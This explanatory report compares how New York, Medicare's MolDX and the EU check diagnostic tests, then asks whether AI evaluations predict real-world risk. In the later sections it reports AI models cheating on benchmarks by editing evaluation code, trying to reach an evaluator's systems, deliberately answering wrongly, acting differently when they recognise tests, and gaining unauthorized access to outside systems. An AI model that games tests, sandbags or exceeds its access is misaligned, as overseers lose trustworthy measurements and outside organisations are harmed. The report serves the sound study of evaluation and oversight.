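Among LDTs that the state had approved by September 2021, 46 percent needed no further information after the laboratory submitted a complete package. Reviewers asked for more information once for 33 percent of the tests, twice for 14 percent, and three or more times for 7 percent. This agrees with the state's statement to the FDA that it cannot approve more than half of applications as first submitted. Its reasons included badly designed tests, too little validation data, and faulty procedures that made the results hard to trust.

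The FDA cited this as evidence that laboratories often validate their tests poorly. It is decent evidence, but some of the requests were for documents or clarification, and the state does not say how many concerned clinical validity. The true rate of problems could also be higher, because the department's figures leave out refused and abandoned applications and may include low-risk tests that nobody reviewed. If a fifth of the approved tests had skipped review, for example, 54 of every 80 reviewed tests, or 68 percent, would have needed more work.

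A laboratory that fails the review cannot use the test on New York samples. The FDA understood from New York that the state rarely withdraws a conditional approval after a full review. Perhaps the panel is good at choosing which tests can start early, or laboratories fix the faults that reviewers find. Deferring reviews would also keep the number of withdrawals low.

Review can interrupt the supply of a test even when nobody doubts its value. In February 2023, Mayo Clinic Laboratories told its New York clients that it would delay a gene test for tumors because the state had to approve minor changes to the test. It said no alternative testing was available and offered to hold or return samples. One notice doesn't show how common such gaps are. A state assembly bill, listed by Smith & Moses in *Permits certain out-of-state clinical laboratories to accept specimens from New York*, would let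 some out-of-state laboratories accept samples when New York has no suitable laboratory.

### MolDX and Medicare payment

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays claims through private regional contractors. One of them, Palmetto GBA, runs MolDX, a program that assesses molecular tests, which mostly analyze DNA or RNA. Several other contractors use MolDX's decisions. Whether MolDX applies to a test generally depends on where the laboratory performs it, whereas New York's rules apply based on where the sample came from.

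A laboratory first registers its test in an online catalogue and receives an identifying code. If the test is an LDT, the laboratory then submits a technical assessment and should stop billing Medicare for the test until the review ends. Palmetto GBA's *Technical Assessment* says that a test must show analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility, and meet Medicare's general condition that care be "reasonable and necessary". A 2023 version of the page adds that CMS had directed MolDX to follow the ACCE criteria. So even a laboratory that could sell a test without following ACCE had a financial reason to answer its questions.

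The *Technical Assessment Checklist* (2025) requires a laboratory to describe the clinical evidence if its test uses new or proprietary technology or algorithms. *MolDX Technical Assessment Forms* (2025) requires a similar summary when existing policies or standards of care have not already established the test's clinical validity or utility. Because the clinical validity of BRAF testing for melanoma is already established, a laboratory that adds such a test can concentrate on showing that it reads the gene correctly. A laboratory that proposes a new marker also has to summarize the clinical evidence for it. This approach seems to direct attention to doubtful clinical claims better than New York's tiers, which can give an experienced laboratory an easier start even when its claim is new.

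The possible outcomes are full, limited or no coverage, according to CGS Medicare (2015), another contractor. ASCP's *Genetic Tests* (2023) reports several successes, including two cancer tests from Guardant that Palmetto GBA agreed to cover in 2022 and a prostate cancer test from MDxHealth. Companies have more reason to announce successes than refusals, so these examples do not show how strict MolDX is.

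A refusal can make the test unprofitable, although it does not make the test illegal. ASCP reports a Medicare payment of $3,500 for another of Guardant's tests, which tracks whether a cancer drug is working. Suppose a laboratory sells 10,000 tests a year at that price, 6,000 of them to Medicare patients. If Medicare stops paying, the laboratory loses $21 million of its $35 million in revenue but still has to pay for its building, its equipment and most of its staff. Few patients could make up the difference. Private plans may also follow the decision. Providence Health Plan, for example, looks up MolDX outcomes in the online catalogue when it applies its Medicare policy to tests from regions that use the program.

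The threat of being refused Medicare coverage is much weaker for other tests. Few pregnant women have Medicare, so a refusal would barely affect a company that sells prenatal screening. OvaSure was cheap enough that many women could have paid for it themselves.

Companies have complained about delays and about the demand for evidence of clinical utility. AJMC's *After delays reimbursement approvals seen for diagnostic tests* describes the scrutiny that Palmetto GBA faced as it increasingly required such evidence. A trial of clinical utility is expensive, and a small company may need Medicare's payments to fund one, but it can get those payments only after it has the results. But if Medicare paid first, it could spend heavily on tests that, like the KIF6 test, turn out not to help.

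The requirement may also be less demanding than it sounds. Medicare agreed to pay for Prolaris, the prostate cancer test that the FDA had criticized for lacking evidence of this kind. Ten days later, the test's maker announced that an influential cancer guideline had included it. The contractors may have required only that the result could change a doctor's choice of treatment, which is easier to show than longer survival or less suffering.

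### The European Union's three kinds of evidence

European manufacturers used to decide for themselves whether most of the test kits they put on the market after 1998 met the legal requirements, according to *Performance evaluation under IVDR*, a paper from BSI, which now certifies kits. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, or IVDR (*Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017), began to apply in May 2022. It brings most kits under outside review and requires three kinds of evidence. The Luxembourg government's page *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (santesecu.public.lu) defines them.

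Scientific validity is the association between the thing measured and a disease or bodily state. Analytical performance is the European term for analytical validity. Clinical performance is a test's ability to give results that correlate with the disease in the people the test is meant for, when the intended users operate it.

Scientific validity and clinical performance together make up what Americans call clinical validity. Separating them helps a reviewer identify why a test is weak. The KIF6 test lacked scientific validity because the gene was not associated with heart disease. The ovarian cancer marker CA-125 has scientific validity because its level tends to rise with the disease, but a screening kit based on it could have poor clinical performance because it would miss many early cancers.

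The manufacturer plans its evaluation, gathers the evidence and writes a report. *MDCG 2022-2* (2022), guidance from an official committee called the Medical Device Coordination Group, requires the manufacturer to keep the evaluation up to date. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical performance study unless it can justify using other data, such as published research or experience from routine testing. It also proposes how much evidence is appropriate and must defend that choice. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, the committee has issued separate guidance for rare diseases, where large studies are impossible.

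The regulation requires evidence to "scientifically demonstrate" that the kit will achieve its intended clinical benefit. That benefit can simply be a correct diagnosis, so a manufacturer does not have to establish clinical utility by running a trial showing that patients do better.

The kit's risk class determines who checks the report, as rapath's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR) — key articles* summarizes. Manufacturers of most kits in class A, the lowest-risk class, still declare that their own products comply. Classes B and C need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government authorizes to inspect manufacturers and their products. Class D, which includes tests that screen donated blood for HIV, also involves a European reference laboratory. If a kit guides the use of a particular drug, as HLA-B\*57:01 kits do for abacavir, the notified body must also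 consult a medicines authority.

A kit that needs a certificate and fails to get one cannot go on sale. The manufacturer can apply to another notified body, but not to two at once, and it must disclose the earlier refusal. The American bill H.R. 8890, which would count New York's approval or a favorable MolDX assessment as an affirmation, has no such rule about refusals.

### In-house tests and late deadlines

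The European rules are much lighter for a hospital that makes its own test. The amended regulation, reproduced in TÜV NORD's *IVDR 2017/746*, does not require a notified body if the hospital uses the test only in-house and does not produce it on an industrial scale. The hospital must run a quality system, review its experience with the test and publish a declaration that the test meets the regulation's general requirements, which include clinical performance. From the end of 2030, it will also have to show why no equivalent kit on the market meets its patients' needs.

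Authorities can inspect the hospital and ask for its evidence, but no outside reviewer has to read that evidence before patients take the test. American LDTs under CLIA also need no such review, but a European hospital has a legal duty to support the clinical claims for its in-house tests. The European exemption is also narrower, and a company that tested samples from all over a country, as the sellers of OvaSure and the KIF6 test did, would probably not qualify.

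Many commercial kits have not yet gone through the new review either. The EU has repeatedly extended the deadlines for tests that were already on sale under the old rules. These tests can stay on the market until the end of 2027 for class D, 2028 for class C, and 2029 for class B, if their manufacturers meet certain conditions, including applying to a notified body on time. A doctor in Europe in late 2026 may therefore order a kit whose clinical evidence nobody outside the company has examined.

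In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026) blames a shortage of notified bodies for the backlog and says delays and high costs are reducing patients' access to tests. She works for an organization that helps Scottish health workers develop new products, so she probably sees these problems first-hand. However, she presents them as widely recognized and does not measure them.

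In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules. Trevino argues in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that commentators have focused on the proposal's effects on other medical devices, such as looser classification for some products and an end to renewing certificates every five years, although its provisions on diagnostic tests have the same legal force. A fixed renewal date has some value for checking clinical validity because it makes a reviewer look again at a marker whose early studies may not have held up. Regular checks could serve the same purpose if reviewers used them to examine new research as well as paperwork.

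RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, supports the proposals and wants some to go further. The TÜV-Verband, in *Medizinprodukte*, warns that the member states' version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members include companies that sell those checks, but the concern is reasonable, since most European kits had no outside review before the regulation. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a single text before the law changes.

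### Comparing the three systems

| | New York | MolDX | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the evidence | State scientists | A Medicare contractor | A notified body, for most commercial kits |
| When | Before use for high-risk tests; later or never for others | Before Medicare pays, though the test may already be on sale | Before sale, except for older kits still awaiting review |
| What the test must show | Analytical and clinical validity | The same, plus clinical utility | Scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance |
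| After a refusal | No testing of New York samples | No Medicare payment | No sale in the EU |

All the reviewers are separate from the laboratory or manufacturer, but their incentives differ. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, which could lose customers if it became known as unusually strict. Laboratories fund New York's program through their permit fees, but they cannot choose a more lenient state's review for their New York samples. MolDX's reviewers work for an insurance program that saves money when they refuse coverage, so they are more likely to reject a useful test than to accept a useless one.

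Nobody has compared the costs on equal terms. New York's *Frequently Asked Questions about LDTs* says the state charges no separate fee for reviewing a test, but a laboratory applying there still has to pay for its own studies and paperwork on top of the permit fees. The FDA expected a laboratory to spend between about $250,000 and $4.5 million preparing a premarket submission under its 2024 rule, so that figure can't be compared directly with New York's lack of a review fee. For a new test under MolDX, the largest cost is probably the research on clinical utility.

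Laboratories seem to find the two American systems less burdensome than FDA review. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (2023), which later sued to stop the FDA's rule, listed the New York and MolDX programs among the areas where the agency could make the rule less harmful. The FDA decided to accept New York's approval in place of its own premarket review, and estimated that this would spare 12.1 percent of LDTs the cost of a submission.

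The FDA's reason was that New York examines much of the same evidence and finds many of the same faults. The two agencies had also largely agreed in their assessments of a tumor test that they reviewed together. This is some evidence that New York's reviewers are competent, but it does not show that patients in New York get better tests than patients in other states. In a comparison that the FDA cited elsewhere in the rule, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every variant with their own tests, and a later reanalysis raised the number to 8. The comparison measured how well laboratories read genes, so it cannot settle whether outside review removes bad clinical claims.

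Researchers could study directly whether New York's review works, because the state's rules don't cover patients in neighboring states. They could take a group of tests whose clinical claims were later discredited, as KIF6's were, and compare how often doctors in New York and in neighboring states had ordered them. If the review works, doctors in New York should have ordered them far less often. The researchers would also need to count the useful tests that reached New York late, because a state could do very well on the first measure by approving no tests at all.

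## Whether a competently run AI evaluation predicts real-world risk

Company staff or outside evaluators usually test an AI model before its release. A test result, such as the share of hacking exercises the model solved, can be accurate and still be a poor predictor of what happens after release.

### What competent testing establishes

Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Competent evaluators make sure every task has a solution and the scoring is correct. They give the model the tools and time to perform as well as it can, prevent it from accessing the answers, and repeat the test often enough to distinguish skill from luck. This work corresponds to establishing a laboratory test's analytical validity, and evaluators often get it wrong.

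In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent plays a customer service worker who talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and has to follow the airline's written policy. The researchers read logs of what 13 models received, did and submitted, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the official answer conflicted with the policy, in eight the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

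Each agent's score was the share of tasks it completed on all of five attempts. This standard is demanding, since an agent that succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row. The average score was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks but 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6 percent on the faulty ones. The original score therefore made the agents look about half as reliable as they were.

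Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. This is a good way to find faults that lower scores, but it would miss a task that agents passed without doing the work. Other evaluators have caught agents finding the solutions to hacking exercises in blog posts, copying a bug fix from a later version of the same software, and editing the evaluation's own code so that it reported success.

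The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once made a mistake setting up a hacking test that left it with no solution. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its logs, but treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

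A score also depends on how much help the model gets. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failures, and adding a missing tool often raises performance by over 10 percent. In one set of hacking tests, agents kept improving as evaluators let them process ten or a hundred times as much text. An evaluator who stops an agent early may report that it lacks an ability when it only needed to process more text.

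Chance also affects scores. If a model solves 60 percent of 50 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent, and a rival that scores 66 percent has solved only three more tasks. Many researchers ignore this uncertainty. *Measuring what matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks to examine whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16 percent of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

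Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but not of a misleading question. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should think of a score roughly as

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Benchmarks normally include only one wording of each question. Running that wording 100 times averages out the random error but doesn't remove any advantage or disadvantage the wording gives the model. Similarly, a laboratory that tests the same 20 carriers three times each reduces random error but doesn't remove any bias from the choice of carriers.

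Two careful teams can run the same benchmark and get different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings of models with those from an earlier project, HELM. The rank correlation (1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated, −1 if opposite) averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because the teams had given the models different instructions about how to answer. The comparison covered only three models, so a single swap in the order would change the correlation a lot.

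### Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

A perfectly run benchmark may still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Jo and Wilson contrast benchmarks with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Everyone agrees that the algorithm should find the disease, without too many false alarms, in the patients doctors will use it on. There is no such agreement about "reasoning", so treating a score as a measure of reasoning assumes a theory of what reasoning is.

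Researchers can still check whether benchmarks agree with one another as expected. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for abilities and 39 for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks, four that barely separated the better models and the four that had disagreed with HELM.

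Benchmarks of the same ability ranked the models similarly, but so did benchmarks of different abilities. For example, a reasoning benchmark's ranking was often about as similar to a knowledge benchmark's as to another reasoning benchmark's. Only the summarization benchmarks ranked the models differently from benchmarks of other abilities.

This doesn't prove that the benchmarks all measure one thing. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, the models in the study ranged from very small to very large, and the larger ones probably do better at most tasks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Still, the high scores a company reports for knowledge, reasoning and comprehension may provide much less than three separate pieces of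 evidence.

The safety benchmarks had nearly the opposite problem. Those that supposedly measured the same thing, such as bias or detection of unsafe content, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Because "bias" may cover several different things, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But if it does, a good result on one bias benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others.

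BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may mostly measure reasoning ability. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so they could announce progress on bias after improving only the model's reasoning.

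Some benchmarks use multiple choice, and others have a second model grade free-text answers. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For instance, a multiple-choice benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous requests agreed better with other multiple-choice benchmarks than with refusal benchmarks that used free-text answers.

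Refusal benchmarks differed, as intended, from benchmarks of over-refusal, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A refusal rate reported alone is therefore as hard to interpret as a test's sensitivity reported without its specificity.

These findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. They do not extend to agents, because every benchmark in the study used single exchanges.

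### Medical advice from a chatbot

Agreement among benchmarks cannot show what happens when people use a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine they were the patient, name the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three AI models. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

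The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Mentioned in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

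The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without an assigned model as for people with one. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most participants chose wrongly.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when the models made good suggestions, users often didn't use them. Across all the conversations, 34 percent of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39 percent of those users listed at the end, so users were barely able to pick out the good suggestions.

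The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more would have had more chances to be right. But this could hardly explain a drop from about 95 percent to about a third.

Tests without human users did not predict how poorly people would do with the models. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80 percent while users succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. When a model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

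The participants were not ill. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score would be poor evidence of that, because these three already had good exam scores.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In medicine, a model's good score overstates the benefit to patients because people using the model succeed less often than its knowledge would suggest. The same gap would make a high score on tests of dangerous knowledge overstate the risk. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, raising fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous work.

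*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other half could use only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

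Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12 percent to 27 percent. They greatly underestimated how hard the tasks would be for both groups.

AI may still have helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. More of its members also reached each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

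So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main result. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled user might have got much more out of the same models, and current models are far more capable. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence of how dangerous today's models are.

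### Forecasting how a model will behave after release

Other tests have predicted real use better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI. The researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as giving forbidden advice or lying about having used a tool. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

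They tried this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the forbidden-content categories, where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time. The usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, did little better than chance, at 54 percent.

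Across three of the releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are thousands of times as common as others, so anyone who knows roughly which ones are common can get a high correlation. A harder test is to beat a forecast that the rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and was no better overall.

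The method did come closer than a forecast of no change on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. But selecting only kinds whose rates changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, and 11 coin flips would give at least eight heads about 11 percent of the time. The comparison with OpenAI's usual tests is more convincing, because both methods were used to predict the direction of the change.

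The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. If they are right, better engineering could fix much of the problem.

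Only the developer has the private conversations this method needs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked five OpenAI models by how often each showed a given failure. The rankings from WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real ones. This second correlation is better evidence that the method works, because it isn't raised by some failures being much more common than others.

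Estimates from the public data were much less accurate for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and rarely involve tools, so they represent an agent's work poorly, much as healthy volunteers poorly represent patients.

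Sheahan and Carroll also compared 11 models from several companies using WildChat and Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates risky situations for a model. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This agreement between tests does not show that either one predicts real-world outcomes. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly be detecting ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. If so, Petri's overall score would reveal less about rare and serious misbehavior than its risky scenarios might lead readers to expect.

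In both studies, OpenAI staff assessed their own method, and outsiders cannot check the private rates. Both studies also measured how often a grader judged that a model had misbehaved, not how many people came to harm. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception before release, it will also miss it afterward, and the forecast will seem accurate.

### Models that recognize a test

The circumstances of a blood test can affect its result, as the stress of a cancer diagnosis may have affected one of the proteins that OvaSure measured. Unlike a blood sample, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result.

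A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. How often it suspects a test also means little without a comparison with ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would recognize every test but couldn't tell tests from real users.

Williams and colleagues made this comparison for an older model, GPT-5.2. They showed it records of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from six groups of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

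Suppose a model could tell tests from real use this well as it worked, and had a harmful habit that appeared in 10 percent of the conversations it did not suspect were tests, and in no others. Evaluators would see the habit in at most 0.11 percent of their tests, while users would see it in about 9.5 percent of their conversations. Even if evaluators made no scoring errors, the risk in real use would be at least 86 times as high as their results indicated.

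This is a hypothetical worst case, because GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question about finished conversations. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of these tests, depending on the type, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how people were overseeing or judging it in 62 to 76 percent of alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. When it did so, the graders judged more often in tests than in real conversations that these thoughts had affected its decisions.

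Counting how often a model says it suspects a test may miss much of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognized 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for the previous version, but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An evaluator who relied on these mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that, in tests before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are getting weaker.

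More realistic tests help. When Williams and colleagues continued real conversations instead of writing their own, all three of their measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Agents are harder to test realistically because they need files, websites and other tools that respond believably. The researchers had another model imitate those tools and asked a judge model to pick the real record from a pair. At first the judge picked the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the right version of the code and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

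Ordinary conversations rarely include the situations that worry evaluators most, such as a chance for the model to disable its own monitoring. Evaluators usually have to invent these situations to see what a model would do, and invented situations are easier for the model to recognize as tests.

### Errors that overstate risk and errors that understate it

Whether an error overstates or understates the risk depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In a test of hacking ability, leaked answers make a model seem more capable and so exaggerate the risk. A model that behaves well because it recognizes the test makes the risk seem smaller than it is.

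| What the evaluators measure | Errors that overstate risk | Errors that understate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can do something dangerous | Leaked answers; shortcuts; users who cannot apply what the model knows | Faulty tasks; missing tools; too little time; refusals scored as inability; deliberate failure |
| How often a model misbehaves | Prompts chosen because they cause trouble; false alarms by the grader | Evaluation awareness; too few conversations; misbehavior that the grader misses |

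Evaluators can easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. If a model declines a hacking exercise, they may score it as a failure, although a user who got around the refusal could use the model's full ability. Deliberate failure is harder to detect. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, and so should answer some incorrectly.

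Evaluators cannot assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a company plans to add protections if its model solves at least 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 20 percent. If half of the tasks are impossible because of faults like those in τ-Bench, the model has solved 40 percent of the sound ones, and the company will release it without the protections its own rule required. Checking the logs for leaked answers would not reveal this. The company can rely on a low score only if it has evidence that the tasks were sound and that the test measured the model's full ability. A high score requires evidence that the model solved the tasks legitimately and that the people the company is worried about could use the result.

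For the rarest harms, the main danger is understating the risk. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could reveal rare failures with far fewer simulated conversations, provided that old conversations contain the situations that cause them. Old conversations may lack those situations if a new model can do things that the old one could not.

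## What oversight of AI evaluators would have to check

A government that wanted to oversee AI testing could approve the evaluators by examining their staff, procedures and records, much as CLIA's inspectors examine a laboratory. It could also validate the evaluations by requiring evidence that a result predicts how a model will behave or what people will do with it. If it only approved evaluators, it would leave the same gap that American law leaves for laboratory-developed tests, because a competent team could run a test flawlessly without anyone having to show what the score predicts.

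Approval would still prevent some serious mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. An inspector could have found the fault by trying to load an outside website from that environment.

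Good records mattered too. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which the company had overlooked and noticed only while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Fixing the connection would have made these tests safe to run, but it would not have shown whether a model that does well on them is more useful to a criminal.

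### What current arrangements check

Most existing standards concern how evaluators work and what they disclose. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1 on the independence, access and transparency that evaluations need. An evaluator could fully meet this standard even if its test didn't predict anything. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including the threat a test is relevant to and how the company interpreted the result. This lets experts criticize the interpretation, but a company can comply even if its interpretation is weak, as long as it describes it fully.

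The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluator's purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. Most of this guidance would improve what laboratories call analytical validity. More uniform methods would also make companies' results easier to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found no safety-testing protocol that covered several kinds of risk and that companies applied consistently to the leading models.

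The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring both kinds of validity. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to evaluations with internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test setting and not a product of poor method, and external validity if it is a good guide to the model's behavior outside the test. These correspond fairly closely to analytical and clinical validity. But the Code sets no minimum accuracy for predicting behavior outside the test and leaves the choice of method largely to the company, so much depends on what evidence EU officials accept.

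Since October 2026, outside evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access, and said that evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and should hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work on the company's premises under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

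Two of the OpenAI projects would examine the evaluations themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the intended task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people on whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. The team will look for this behavior in evaluations and in OpenAI's daily use of the models. If the team can compare the two, it could learn whether the tests predict how the models behave in use.

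These projects are too new to have shown much, and their access is limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the program appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

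| Arrangement | What it covers about the evaluator | What it covers about the meaning of a result |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Independence, access and transparency | Nothing directly |
| STREAM | Little | The company's explanation, for readers to judge |
| NIST's draft | Methods of testing and reporting | Whether the benchmark suits its purpose |
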